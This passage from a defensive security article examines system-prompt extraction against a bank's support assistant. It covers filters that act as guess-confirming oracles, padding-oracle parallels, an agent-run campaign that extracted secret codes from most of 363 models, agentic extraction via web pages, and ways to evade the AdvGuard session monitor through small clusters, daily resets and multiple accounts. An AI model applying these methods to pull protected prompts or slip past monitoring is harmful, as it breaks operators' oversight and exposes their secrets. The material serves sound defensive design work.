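| Refund tool crashes | "KeyError: goodwill_override, refund_rules.py, line 212" | An override exists, and which file handles it | "Something went wrong on our side. Please try again later." |
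| Message is too long | "Limit 8,000 tokens, received 8,310" | The limit and, by subtraction, the length of the hidden text | "Please keep your message under 2,000 characters." |
| Input filter blocks a request | "Blocked by list: prompt-extraction-english" | The filter looks for English wording, so another language may work | "I can't help with that here. You can ask me about fees, cards and payments." |
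| Output filter blocks a reply | "Reply withheld: matches system prompt" | The model wrote the secret, so a disguised copy may get through | Same as for the input filter |
| Model refuses | "I can't discuss branch closures until we announce them" | The bank plans to close branches | Same as for the input filter |
| Refund exceeds the limit | "Rejected: annual_waiver_limit = 75" | The limit and the name of the setting | "This is more than I can refund. Our staff can review it." |

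The input filter, the output filter and the model now all refuse in the same words. A customer can still find the refund limit by trying different amounts, even with the new error message. Fixed wording also cannot hide that a block happened, which can itself confirm a guess.

### The case for informative errors

Vague error messages can hinder honest users as well as attackers. MITRE warns that cryptic errors can confuse users, and OWASP says messages should contain enough detail for a user to respond properly.

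*Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a harmless question that Azure's filter blocked. The question, in Polish, was about the types of capital relationships that matter when a lender groups its credit risks. The log records the error on the fifth attempt. A bank employee who saw only "I can't help with that" might keep rewording such a question without knowing that a filter had mistaken it for an attack.

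This developer had a detailed error in the log. Another developer, on Microsoft's forum, had a research assistant that sometimes stopped with "content_filter" as the only reason. The developer could not tell whether the prompt or the model's output had caused the block, and wondered whether a search result might have caused it. Developers need more detail than that, but they can get it from a log without showing it to users.

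The objection is stronger when a customer wants to contest a decision. Customers can't dispute a rule they don't know, and a reference number helps only if staff can look up the reason, explain it and correct a mistake. If a customer asks why the bank refused a refund, staff should disclose the $75 limit, since the refund tool enforces it whether or not customers know about it.

In the chat itself, giving a few broad reasons is a sensible compromise. The bank could use one message for each of four situations: the customer's text is too long, the assistant cannot help with the request, the request needs a member of staff, and there is a temporary fault. These messages help the customer decide what to do next without describing the filters.

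A choice among four messages carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, which is less than a detailed error carries. Microsoft's annotations, for example, give one of four severity levels for each of four kinds of content. That makes 4⁴ = 256 combinations, or up to eight bits, not counting the field for prompt attacks.

A customer blocked by mistake still won't know that a filter was responsible. The bank can suggest trying different words, which helps attackers little because they would do that anyway. After a second block, the assistant should offer to connect the customer to a member of staff, since a customer who keeps rewording the same question starts to look like an attacker.

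## How blocking a reply can confirm a guess

Suppose the bank has changed its error messages so that every refusal reads the same. A customer asks the assistant to repeat the phrase "fees up to 30 pounds", and it does. The customer then tries "fees up to 40 pounds" and gets the standard refusal. The bank's 5-gram filter blocked the reply because those five words are in the system prompt, so the customer now knows the limit.

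Security researchers use the term "oracle" for any observable difference in a system's behaviour that lets an attacker answer a yes-or-no question about a secret. A filter that blocks exactly the replies containing a secret is a very good oracle, because a block always means that the attacker's guess was right.

The attacker can test many amounts at once. If the limit is a whole number of pounds from 1 to 100, one message can ask for the first 50 phrases. The limit is among those 50 amounts if the reply is refused, and among the other 50 if it comes back in full. By halving the remaining amounts each time, the attacker can find the limit with at most seven such lists.

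### Why halving is so fast

Halving also works on secrets that nobody could guess outright. A random 16-character code drawn from 62 symbols (uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits) has 62¹⁶ possible values, or about 4.8 × 10²⁸.

Suppose each response reliably shows whether the next character is in a chosen half of the candidates. The candidates shrink from 62 to 31, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1. Six questions are enough to identify each character, so 16 × 6 = 96 questions are enough to identify the 16-character code.

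This calculation is idealised because it needs an oracle that can confirm one character at a time. A filter that blocks only the complete code lets through a guess with 15 correct characters just as it lets through a guess with none, so the attacker has to try whole codes. A canary string of 16 random characters is therefore safe from this attack, as long as the filter looks only for the whole string.

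However, filters often look for fragments because they have to catch partial leaks. Suppose the bank's filter blocks any reply with three consecutive characters of the code. There are 62³ = 238,328 three-character strings, and the code contains 14 of them. An attacker who asks the assistant to repeat lists of 31 strings would need about 500 lists on average to include a true fragment, and five more questions to identify it.

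From then on the attacker knows two neighbouring characters. With a list of 31 strings that start with those two, the attacker can test whether the next character is in a given half of the alphabet, as in the calculation. Finding the 13 missing characters takes 78 such lists, which brings the total for the whole code to roughly 600. If the filter reacted only to eight characters in a row, the first hit alone would take around 700 billion lists.

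A filter that catches shorter leaks also reveals more when it blocks replies. Ordinary wording makes this worse because an attacker can guess most of it. Although a run of five words is far longer than three characters, only the amount is uncertain in "fees up to 40 pounds".

### Padding errors in encrypted connections

Cryptographers had the same problem. In 2002, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed how to decrypt messages without the key by sending altered copies to the receiver and watching for errors.

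CBC encrypts a message in blocks of, for example, eight bytes. The sender fills the last block with padding, which is one byte of value 1, two bytes of value 2, and so on. The receiver decrypts the message and reports an error if the padding does not have this form.

The attacker takes an intercepted block y and puts a block r of their own in front of it. The receiver then computes

x = D(y) ⊕ r,

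where D is decryption with the secret key and ⊕ (XOR) combines two blocks bit by bit. The attacker varies the last byte of r until the error disappears, which usually means that x now ends in 1. The last byte of D(y) must then be the last byte of r, XORed with 1. Next, the attacker sets that byte so that x ends in 2, and varies the byte before it until the error disappears again.

Each byte takes 128 attempts on average, so an eight-byte block takes about 1,024, although there are 2⁶⁴ possible blocks. Combining D(y) with the block that originally came before y gives the message text.

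Staying silent instead of returning an error message is also unsafe. Vaudenay points out that in IPsec, a protocol for encrypting network traffic, receivers discard badly padded messages and log them. He argues that an attacker could probably still learn one bit of information from the receiver's inactivity.

A server using TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, checked a message's padding and then its message authentication code, which reveals tampering. Developers changed common TLS implementations to send the same error whichever check failed. But a server that found bad padding skipped the second check, so it answered sooner.

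Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues measured the difference in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*. They sent the longest messages permitted, so that the skipped check would have taken as long as possible. The server took 21.57 milliseconds on average to reject bad padding and 23.63 to reject a bad authentication code. Single measurements varied by almost as much as this gap, so the team repeated each test until the result was clear.

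TLS also ended the session after every error, and the next session used a new key. The attack still worked because an e-mail program sent the same password each time, and Outlook Express opened new sessions by itself every few minutes. Canvel and colleagues calculated that an attacker with a dictionary of likely passwords had an even chance of recovering an eight-character password within 166 sessions.

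*Timing-based attacks on SSL/TLS with CBC encryption* (2003), an advisory for OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS, describes a fix that checks the authentication code even when the padding is wrong. The advisory describes this only as minimising the leak. In 2013, two researchers found another timing difference in the same step, which the earlier fixes had not removed.

### Three models asked to repeat a list

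Asking a model to repeat some text is the closest equivalent to a padding check when its prompt contains a secret. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* includes a small test of this kind. The researchers put a random 16-character code in the system prompt and told the model never to reveal it or to confirm or deny guesses. They then asked the model to repeat a list of three-character strings exactly.

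The control list contained no part of the code. Another list added "Hpw", the code's first three characters, and a third added "hpw", which does not occur in the code. The researchers ran each list 20 times on each of three models and counted the refusals:

| Model | Control list | With "Hpw" | With "hpw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 10 | 0 |
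| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true fragment clearly made MiMo and DeepSeek more likely to refuse. All eight of MiMo's refusals came in the 20 trials with the fragment rather than the 20 controls. If the fragment had no effect, the chance of this would be about 0.16%. All ten of DeepSeek's refusals also came in trials with the fragment, for which the chance would be about 0.02%.

MiMo's three refusals for "hpw" are too few to distinguish from chance, since the same calculation gives about 12%. The paper calls MiMo's behaviour case-sensitive, but eight refusals against three is weak evidence for that, much weaker than DeepSeek's ten against none.

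Some of MiMo's replies revealed more than a yes or no. Two of the printed samples repeat 25 strings and leave out the last one, with a note that it overlaps with confidential information. Such a reply identifies the fragment, so the attacker doesn't need to halve the list. DeepSeek's refusals included no explanation.

All these refusals came from the models themselves, not from an external filter. The instruction not to confirm or deny guesses may even have helped reveal the correct guess, because a model that repeats wrong guesses but refuses to repeat the right one has confirmed it.

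The researchers already knew the code and tested only one true fragment, so they did not recover it this way. An attacker would have to send long lists of similar strings, and a model might refuse them all as suspicious. DeepSeek had also disclosed its whole code in response to an ordinary request in the study's main campaign, so an attacker would hardly need the oracle there. MiMo-V2.6-Pro is not on the paper's list of models that disclosed the code, so its refusals are more interesting.

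Although MiMo refused only 40% of the time, a single refusal is strong evidence that a guess is correct, because MiMo never refused the control list. The attacker mainly has to repeat the questions that the model answers normally. If MiMo refused every true fragment at this rate, the chance of missing a given fragment in 15 attempts would be 0.6¹⁵, or about 0.05%. Asking all 96 idealised questions 15 times would take 1,440 requests. A filter that compares strings would be an even better oracle, because it gives the same result every time.

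An attacker can also learn about the filter itself. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that a guardrail's observable decisions are enough to train a copy of it.

### Filters that leaked keys the model had never seen

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues ran more thorough experiments on output filters in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), though the secret was in the training data rather than a system prompt. They studied filters that stop a model from reproducing its training data word for word. If a model produces a passage with such a filter on, the passage cannot have been in the training data.

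Showing that a passage was in the data is harder, since a model may fail to write it simply because the text is unlikely. The team therefore repeated the passage many times in the prompt, so that any capable model would keep repeating it. If the model still wrote something else, the filter had almost certainly intervened.

The main experiment was a simulation with GPT-Neo, a family of small open models. The team built a filter from every run of 20 tokens in the models' training data, then added 1,000 private keys of the kind used to log in to servers, each 512 characters long. These keys were in the filter but not in the training data.

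When the next token would have completed a forbidden sequence, the filter replaced it with the most likely permitted token instead of refusing. This gave no protection, because the attacker knew which token should have come next.

The attack began with the standard line that opens every such key file. It tried candidates for the next token, starting with the most common, and went back whenever it reached a dead end. The results hardly depended on model size. The attack recovered 90.3% of the keys against the smallest of three models (125 million parameters), with an average of 376,000 queries, and 89.8% against the largest (2.7 billion), with an average of 344,000. The figures for the middle model were almost the same as for the largest.

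That is a lot of queries, but nobody could guess a 512-character key outright. The similar results for all three sizes make sense, since the keys came from the filter. The models are very old now, but newer ones should be at least as good at continuing a repeated pattern, which is all the attack requires.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a real product, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had a filter to stop it from reproducing its training data. They took code that programmers had added over time to tqdm, a popular open-source project, and checked which pieces Copilot would write with the filter on. It could write the code from every sampled change after October 2021, so GitHub had probably collected the training data by then. The test misjudged some older code, and the team thought the filter probably matched text only approximately. Still, the test indicated when the training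 data was collected, even though the filter's workings were unknown.

### Hiding the match

The echo probe did not include any defences, and Debenedetti and colleagues generally assumed that systems had none against this kind of attack. The following judgements about how well each remedy would work therefore rest mostly on reasoning.

Identical refusal messages do little to stop an attacker from confirming a guess. They can hide which layer blocked the reply, but an attacker who asks for a phrase only has to see whether it comes back, so a polite refusal, an error and an empty reply are equally informative.

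The bank could instead make refusals independent of the secret. If the assistant refuses every request to repeat text, a refusal no longer confirms a guess. An allow-list of topics has roughly this effect, since a request to repeat a list of phrases is not about banking. However, customers sometimes have a good reason to ask for text to be repeated, such as checking a payment reference. The attacker can also hide a guess in a question about an allowed topic, such as fees.

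Alternatively, the output filter can ignore matches to text in the user's own message. A customer who gets back a phrase they typed learns nothing new, so the filter can let both "30 pounds" and "40 pounds" through. This stops the simplest form of the attack and adds almost no overhead. It fails if the attacker gets the model to construct the guess, for instance from a version spelled backwards, because the message then doesn't contain the finished phrase.

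The exemption also lets an attacker learn the limit in one reply. The attacker can type all 100 phrases and ask which is true, and the filter will ignore the correct answer because the attacker supplied that text. The bank should therefore apply the exemption only when a reply repeats everything the user asked to have repeated, not when it picks one item.

An input filter that contains a secret has the same problem. Blocking messages that include the internal name of the refund tool catches people who have seen a leak, but it also lets everyone else test guesses at the name. It would be better to let such a message through and send staff an alert that the customer cannot see.

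A substitute reply helps only if it looks like the reply to a wrong guess. The GPT-Neo filter failed because it changed the text the attacker was waiting for, and a decoy password would fail for the same reason. PromptKeeper's method of having the model answer again with a dummy prompt is more promising, because a model without the secret in its input should repeat the attacker's whole list of guesses, including the true fragment, as it would if every guess were wrong.

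An attacker may still notice the switch to the dummy prompt. They could add a question that only the real prompt can answer, such as the assistant's name, and see whether the answer changes. The bank can prevent that by putting the name and other harmless details in the dummy prompt too. Writing a second reply also takes extra time, which could reveal the switch. Following OpenSSL's example, the bank could produce both replies every time and discard one, but this would roughly double the cost of running the model.

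Blocking some harmless replies at random only slows the attacker down. If the filter blocked every match and a random fifth of harmless replies, a wrong guess would be refused five times in a row only 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of the time, so five attempts would usually be enough to test a guess. The bank would also refuse one honest request in five. Giving the same message the same result each time would stop the attacker from learning anything by repeating it exactly, but the attacker could reorder the list to get a new result.

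Debenedetti and colleagues examine a different kind of filter, which remembers all users' requests and rejects any that resembles an earlier one. An attacker could submit an image to find out whether somebody else had already sent it, and in their test this worked for all 2,000 images. They suggest, but did not test, letting the filter tolerate a random number of similar requests before it reacts. This may be harder to defeat by repetition than ordinary noise, because each repeat also counts as a similar request.

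The bank could also end the conversation after a match, as TLS did. The attacker would then learn of only one match per conversation, but could continue in the next one because the system prompt stays the same, as the password did. A canary string that changes every session avoids this, because the attacker can't combine answers about different strings.

### Keeping the secret away from the model and the filter

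The most reliable remedy is to keep the secret out of both the model and the filter. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* and OWASP both advise developers to keep secrets out of the system prompt. A model that has never been given the code has no basis for treating "Hpw" differently from any other string.

Removing a secret from the prompt is not enough if a filter still checks replies for it, as the GPT-Neo keys showed. Storing the secret in scrambled form doesn't help either. The GPT-Neo filter was a Bloom filter, which stores only traces computed from the text, but an attacker only needs to see which replies it blocks. If the bank wants to check replies for the refund tool's API key, the filter should block only those that contain the complete key. It would then miss a reply that contains half of the key, but this is acceptable if the model never receives the key.

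Some rules have to stay in the prompt because the assistant needs them, but the bank can often write them so that a refusal reveals nothing. For example, if the assistant declines to discuss the future of any branch, a customer who asks about Elm Street gets the same refusal as one who asks about a branch that will stay open.

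## Attackers who spread extraction over many requests

A patient attacker spreads extraction over many requests, sessions or accounts and learns from each response. If each attempt has the same chance p of getting past every defence, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the bank's filters and model together stop 99% of attempts, so p = 0.01. Over 300 attempts, the attacker has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once.

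One success can be enough, because an attacker who gets the whole prompt can publish it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* mentions public collections on GitHub where people post system prompts extracted from dozens of AI products.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The 95% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true. A keyword filter that blocks a message once will block the same message all 300 times. Small changes of wording help the attacker only if they change whatever triggered the block.

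An average of 1% can also hide large differences between applications. Suppose one application in a hundred leaks every time and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one application at random then has a 1% chance of success, whether they make one attempt on it or 300.

Attackers who learn from responses can do much better than the formula suggests. If a secret contains H bits of information and each reply leaks ℓ bits on average, the attacker needs at least H/ℓ queries, according to *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025). A whole-dollar refund limit between $1 and $100 contains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, so seven clear yes-or-no answers are enough. At 0.05 bits per reply, the attacker needs at least 133 queries. According to the same paper, attackers who want to stay unnoticed may have to use safe-looking queries that leak little. A monitor can therefore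 slow attackers down even if it never catches them.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive how the number of queries depends on the attacker's tolerance for failure. If ε is the chance of failure and I the information leaked per query, they put the minimum at

N = log₂(1/ε) / I.

Under this formula, cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% only doubles the number of queries needed. The formula describes noisy signals well, but it cannot be a strict minimum, because one clear answer reveals a yes-or-no secret with no error, while the formula gives seven queries for an error of 1%.

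The experiments covered seven models and three kinds of attack, including system prompt extraction. Adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the answers' token probabilities, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's written reasoning. Attacks that paraphrased their requests without using the replies needed far more queries and gained little from the extra information. The bank's customers have no use for token probabilities and little use for the model's reasoning, so the bank should hide both.

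### The Nevan campaign

An AI agent can send the many requests that this kind of attack needs. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, the source of the echo probe in the previous section, mainly reports a campaign called Nevan. The campaign targeted 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each model had to protect the same 16-character code as in the probe. The attacker was an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a researcher steered the agent through a chat.

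The agent got the exact code from 296 of the 363 models, or about 82%. Of the rest, 17 were unusable for the test, and the agent failed to get the code from the other 50. It also got the code from four models released after the researchers had finalized their list, bringing the total to 300.

Of the 300 captures, 170 involved a language other than English, and 119 of those involved French. The agent tried French first and moved on from each model once it had the code, so these counts do not show that French works best.

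Extraction was quick for most models. Seven ready-made techniques, such as asking for a translation or a simpler version of the instructions, produced 234 of the extracted prompts. The agent then worked unattended for about five and a half hours, mostly trying more languages and new pretexts, and extracted prompts from another 59 models. At least 272 of the 300 successful conversations consisted of a single message.

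With the researcher steering again, the agent then held 2,723 more conversations, mainly with models that had resisted so far, and made only one more capture. If each conversation had an independent 1% chance of success, about 27 would have succeeded. The models clearly differed in how easily they leaked, and a long run of failures against one model was a sign that the next attempt would probably fail too.

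GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were among the 50 models that resisted extraction. Newer models were not always safer, since GPT-5 resisted and the later GPT-5.4 did not. The researchers warn that a model that resisted these techniques may still be vulnerable to others.

Nevan tested models without external filters. A capture counted only if the exact code appeared in the reply, so an output filter that searched for the code would have blocked every successful reply. To get past such a filter, the agent would have needed a disguised copy of the code, which the study did not count as a capture. The 82% is therefore a leak rate for unprotected models and is weak evidence of how a persistent attacker would fare against the bank's firewall.

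### Extraction from agents

Many LLM services no longer show users everything the model writes. For example, an agent that operates a web browser may show only its clicks and the text it types. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ExtraHerO, an attack on such services that reconstructs a prompt piece by piece.

ExtraHerO starts from a template of what system prompts usually contain, such as a role, a list of tools and an output format. It uses a first round of queries to fill in a rough outline, then works on each part separately. After every reply, one model updates the reconstruction and lists what seems to be missing, and another writes the next query to find it. A third component tracks how many new words each round adds. It ends the search when the replies stop adding anything new, and changes direction when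 the reconstruction appears to be growing with invented text.

Li and colleagues tried ExtraHerO on a GPT-4o chatbot with 150 system prompts and on six agents that operate phones, browsers or PCs. They measured the share of a prompt's important terms, such as tool names and rules, that the attack recovered. On the chatbot, it recovered 31% on average, compared with 20% for the best earlier attack. On the agents, it recovered between 4% and 77%, while the earlier attacks usually recovered none.

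The agents received the attack as text on a malicious web page and typed their answers into the page. A filter that checks only the user's messages would miss both, so an assistant that reads web pages also needs filters on what it reads from them and what it types into them.

The only defence in the test was an added instruction to ignore requests for the prompt:

| Attack | Important terms recovered: no defence | With instruction | Similarity in meaning: no defence | With instruction |
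|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtraHerO | 49.9% | 14.6% | 81.4% | 72.6% |
| Best earlier attack by terms recovered | 24.9% | 14.8% | 62.5% | 47.4% |

With the instruction in place, ExtraHerO no longer recovered more terms than the other attacks. Its reconstructions stayed fairly close to the prompt in meaning, but that is weak evidence of a serious leak, because another attack in the main chatbot test scored 63% for similarity while recovering only 5% of the important terms. Li and colleagues had not designed ExtraHerO to get past defences, and they did not test it against an external filter or a session monitor.

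They also report that a stolen prompt helps with later attacks. A prompt injection against the chatbot succeeded 13% of the time without the extracted prompt and 77% of the time with the version ExtraHerO extracted. However, the two injections were worded differently, which probably explains some of the improvement, because even the output of an attack that recovered almost no important terms raised the success rate to 41%.

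### Rate limits and the price of an account

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. The bank's gateway already counts each account's requests, so it could stop accepting messages after, say, 50 in a day. The table shows how long this would delay some of the attacks described so far, if they worked as calculated:

| Attack | Requests | One account | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
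| Finding a refund limit by halving | 7 | 1 day | 1 day |
| 300 attempts with a 1% chance each | 300 | 6 days | 1 day |
| Finding a 16-character code with an unreliable oracle | 1,440 | 29 days | 2 days |
| Reading a 2,000-byte prompt through an eight-value field | 5,334 | 107 days | 6 days |

Rate limits help against attacks that collect a long secret in small pieces. They don't protect a short fact, and they would not have stopped most of Nevan's single-message captures.

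A limit also helps more when additional accounts are hard to get. A new customer of the bank has to prove their identity, so an attacker who wants 20 accounts has to recruit 20 people or commit a good deal of fraud. If a chatbot asks only for an e-mail address, an attacker can open an almost unlimited number of accounts. A chatbot without a login has to count requests by network address, which an attacker can change.

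Monitoring makes extraction more expensive by forcing attackers to replace closed accounts. If an account costs $10 and the application closes it after 30 suspicious requests, 300 attempts cost $100. That may put off someone who is merely curious, but not a competitor who wants the prompt.

The bank could also set a much lower limit on blocked requests than on requests in general. Honest customers seldom trigger a filter several times in a day, while an attacker who uses blocks to test guesses has to trigger it repeatedly. But the attacker would still learn something from each block before reaching the limit.

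According to Li and colleagues, earlier automated attacks send many queries in bursts, which rate limits can easily catch. ExtraHerO sends its queries one after another, so a bank that looked only for sudden bursts could miss it.

### AdvGuard, step by step

A session monitor tracks both the number of requests and how they relate to each other. The most detailed published design for detecting extraction this way is AdvGuard, by Nayan and colleagues, whose classifier was covered under input filters. It works in five steps.

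1. The classifier checks each message separately and blocks the riskiest.

2. A message that passes joins a similarity graph of the session. AdvGuard computes an embedding of the message and finds the most similar earlier message. If their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, it draws a link between them and records the similarity as the link's weight. The threshold comes from 10,000 harmless queries, so that ordinary messages mostly stay unconnected.

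3. Linked messages form clusters, and AdvGuard adds up the weights in each cluster. A cluster of 30 messages has 29 links, because each message links to at most one earlier message. If the average similarity is 0.7, the cluster scores about 20, while three loosely related questions about a card might score 1.2. Once a cluster has 30 messages, Grubbs' test, a standard test for outliers, compares the largest score with the others:

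   G = (largest score − mean score) / standard deviation.

4. A customer who keeps rewording a complaint can also produce an unusually large cluster. A small neural network therefore classifies any cluster that fails the outlier test. It receives the weights of the links and the way they connect, but not the words of the messages. For example, it can distinguish a chain, in which each message resembles the one before, from a star, in which many messages resemble a single one.

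5. If the network classifies the cluster as an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further requests in that session.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant which guidelines it follows on fees, then how those guidelines define a fee, then for the precise wording. Each question could be innocent, but thirty variations on them would form a large cluster, even if the classifier had allowed every one.

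### How AdvGuard compares with other filters

Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four attacks into five collections of harmless queries. They compared AdvGuard with PromptGuard 2 and LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit that also checks one message at a time. The ranges show the lowest and highest results across the five collections:

| | PromptGuard 2 | LLM Guard | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
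| Recall: Zhang and colleagues' requests | 94.5–96.9% | 92.0–96.4% | 91.1–100% |
| Recall: PromptFuzz | 91.0–94.7% | 92.8–94.5% | 93.3–99.9% |
| Recall: PLeak | 56.7–57.4% | 77.3–78.5% | 94.4–98.7% |
| Recall: LeakAgent | 34.9–35.5% | 71.3–72.4% | 94.1–99.5% |
| False positive rate, all four attacks | 3.4–12.5% | 0.7–7.0% | 0–3.4% |

AdvGuard had little advantage on handwritten extraction requests, and on some collections it caught fewer than PromptGuard 2. It had a large lead on PLeak and on LeakAgent, which trains a model by trial and error to write queries that cause leaks. Part of that lead probably comes from training, because Nayan and colleagues trained AdvGuard on extraction requests but used the other two filters as released.

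The experiments on conversations give better evidence for the graph. On WildChat, adding the graph and the outlier test to the classifier raised recall from 69% to 100% and cut the false positive rate from 18.3% to 6.7%. The neural network cut the false positive rate further, to 3.2%.

The team also put AdvGuard between four open models and two of the attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, which let them react to refusals. The attacks recovered the exact prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence, but in at most 1% with AdvGuard. The attacker's reconstruction contained the whole prompt in 74% to 98% of cases without a defence and 1% to 9% with AdvGuard.

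The worst of these results came from LeakAgent against Qwen 2.5, where the reconstruction still had a ROUGE-L score of 0.52 (1 is a perfect match), so AdvGuard did not always prevent partial leaks. PromptKeeper had a lower score of 0.34 in the same test. AdvGuard's practical advantage is that it needs neither the prompt nor the model's replies.

The paper's F1 scores are less reliable than its other figures. It reports that one query in ten was an attack. At that proportion, a recall of 99.95% and a false positive rate of 3.4% give an F1 score of about 87%, but the paper reports 98%.

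### What AdvGuard's design leaves open

AdvGuard's graph does nothing until a cluster contains 30 related messages, and messages that the classifier blocks never enter the graph. An attacker can therefore get 29 related messages through to the model with only the classifier checking them. If each has a 1% chance of causing a leak, the attacker succeeds about 25% of the time before the graph analysis starts.

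Nayan and colleagues chose this minimum because larger clusters made detection more accurate. In one of their tests, checking clusters of ten messages caught 62% of attack queries, while waiting for 30 caught 98% and eliminated false positives. However, the graph offers no protection against a short attack, and almost all of Nevan's winning conversations were very short.

AdvGuard also clears its graph periodically, for example every 24 hours. An attacker who sends 29 related messages a day could finish 300 attempts in 11 days without forming a large enough cluster. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that resets leave some room for slow attacks, but argue that the classifier still checks every message and that the attacker must start again each day.

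An attacker could make the same 300 attempts faster by opening more accounts, and with 11 accounts they could take an afternoon. The threat model explicitly excludes attackers who coordinate several accounts or sessions.

An attacker can also vary the approach by asking for a translation, claiming to conduct an audit, and giving the model a form to fill in. These requests may be too different to link, and each would then start its own cluster. Switching languages might have the same effect. All the test prompts were in English, so the recall figures don't cover the methods used in more than half of Nevan's captures.

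The test traffic may have made the clusters easier to spot. Each of the three conversation streams contained between 8,056 and 9,276 queries and was apparently treated as a single session. Roughly one query in ten was an attack, so the graph had more than 800 attack messages to connect in each stream, while a customer's session at the bank might contain ten messages in total. Grubbs' test also needs at least three values, so it cannot be used on a session with only one or two clusters.

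The PLeak test raises a similar concern. PLeak searches for effective wording on a model the attacker controls, so a real attacker would send only the best results to the target. Nayan and colleagues sent all the candidates through AdvGuard, which made the attack much more conspicuous than it had to be.

The protected models were GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, all small or old by current standards. A more capable model might reveal more in response to the few requests that get through, which would raise the leakage figures. AdvGuard's recall would not change, because it depends only on the incoming messages.

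PLeak and LeakAgent react to AdvGuard's refusals, but they were not built to evade it and do not try to keep their queries dissimilar or their clusters small. Nayan and colleagues argue that an attacker who did so would need more queries and would find it harder to combine the answers. That is plausible for a long prompt that has to be reconstructed in stages, but less so for a single fact or a prompt that leaks in one reply. Nayan and colleagues did not test such an attack, so the 98% to 100% recall in conversations measures how well AdvGuard catches attackers who do not know how it works.

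### A leakage budget for each user

The bank could limit how much each customer can learn instead of looking for suspicious behaviour. Kaneko and Baldwin use the term "leakage budget" for the information that one query reveals. The bank could apply the same idea to a customer's whole history. It would set a maximum number of bits that the customer can learn about its protected facts, subtract what each reply reveals, and stop answering related questions when the budget runs out.

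Suppose the refund limit is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, and the bank allows each customer to learn three bits of information about it. Asking whether $50 is too much reveals about one bit, because the answer rules out about half of the values. After three such questions, the customer has narrowed the limit to 12 or 13 values. The bank's assistant then refers any further refund request to staff.

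The budget keeps the exact limit secret, but an attacker can still learn that the limit lies between $70 and $82, which is most of what they wanted. Bits measure how far the attacker has narrowed the possibilities, not the resulting harm.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, provide formal support for judging answers together. They studied hazardous knowledge about biology and chemistry, not system prompts. In their attack, one model breaks a forbidden question into harmless-looking smaller ones, puts these to the target model and combines the answers. They measured what the attacker gained by how much its belief in the correct answer changed:

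leakage = p_after · log(p_after / p_before)

An attacker whose confidence in the forbidden answer rises from 25% to 90% gains 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.25), or about 1.7 bits, even if no single reply contained that answer.

A safety filter checked every question and reply, and the number of exchanges was limited. The attack typically used six exchanges. With Mistral-7B as the attacking model, it triggered the filter about 0.3 times per attack, compared with 1.2 to 2.1 times for an established jailbreak method. With a small Llama model, it triggered the filter even less often. The attack also gained more information than the jailbreak in all four comparisons, although one difference could easily have been due to chance. A system that blocks users after several flags would have missed most of these attacks.

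Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence called information censorship, which limits the expected leakage. One version sometimes returns an empty reply, with a probability that depends on how much the real reply could leak in the worst case. They prove that such limits make the model less useful to honest users, because the same information can serve good and bad purposes.

The hardest part for the bank would be measuring the leakage. Choosing replies from a short, fixed list limits how much each reply can reveal, but free text has no such simple limit, and what it reveals depends on what the customer already knows. The bank would have to estimate the leakage for each protected fact, probably with another model, and an attacker could exploit that model's mistakes. A leakage budget is therefore more practical for templates and small form fields than for open conversation.

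If the assistant suddenly refuses to discuss refunds once a customer reaches the limit, the customer can infer that the earlier questions were close to something protected. The assistant would give away less by neutrally referring the customer to staff after a few refund requests, whatever the amounts.

### The privacy cost of linking accounts

A budget for each user works only if the bank can tell users apart. An attacker with two accounts, each with a budget of three bits, can get six bits, which narrows 100 possible limits to one or two. Glukhov and colleagues' guarantee likewise applies only to attackers who can ask a limited number of questions.

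The bank could easily link several accounts that belong to one verified customer. Linking different customers who work together is harder, because the bank would have to compare their devices, network addresses or messages, and a family that shares a computer could look like a group of attackers. If one family member used up the shared budget or got the session blocked, the others would lose access.

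Detecting slow attacks also requires keeping records for longer. To collect 30 related messages from someone who sends only two a day, the bank would have to keep its similarity graph for 15 days. Customers' messages to a bank may mention debts, illness or divorce, and most of the people in such a record would have done nothing suspicious. Storing embeddings instead of text would not remove this privacy concern, because embeddings still contain information about what customers wrote.

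A history shared between customers can create a new leak, because a block may reveal that another customer sent a similar message, as with the image filter in the previous section.

Nayan and colleagues leave longer memory and privacy-preserving ways of combining records to future work. In the meantime, the bank could share only daily counts of blocked requests, and only between accounts with a strong existing connection, such as the same verified owner. It could keep messages within each account and let staff compare them only after an alert. This would miss a careful group using unconnected accounts, but it would avoid pooling every customer's conversations in one database to protect a $75 refund limit.

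## The cost of blocking legitimate requests

Every filter described so far blocks some harmless messages. This matters more when harmless messages far outnumber attacks, as they do for a support assistant.

### False alarms at 100,000 requests a day

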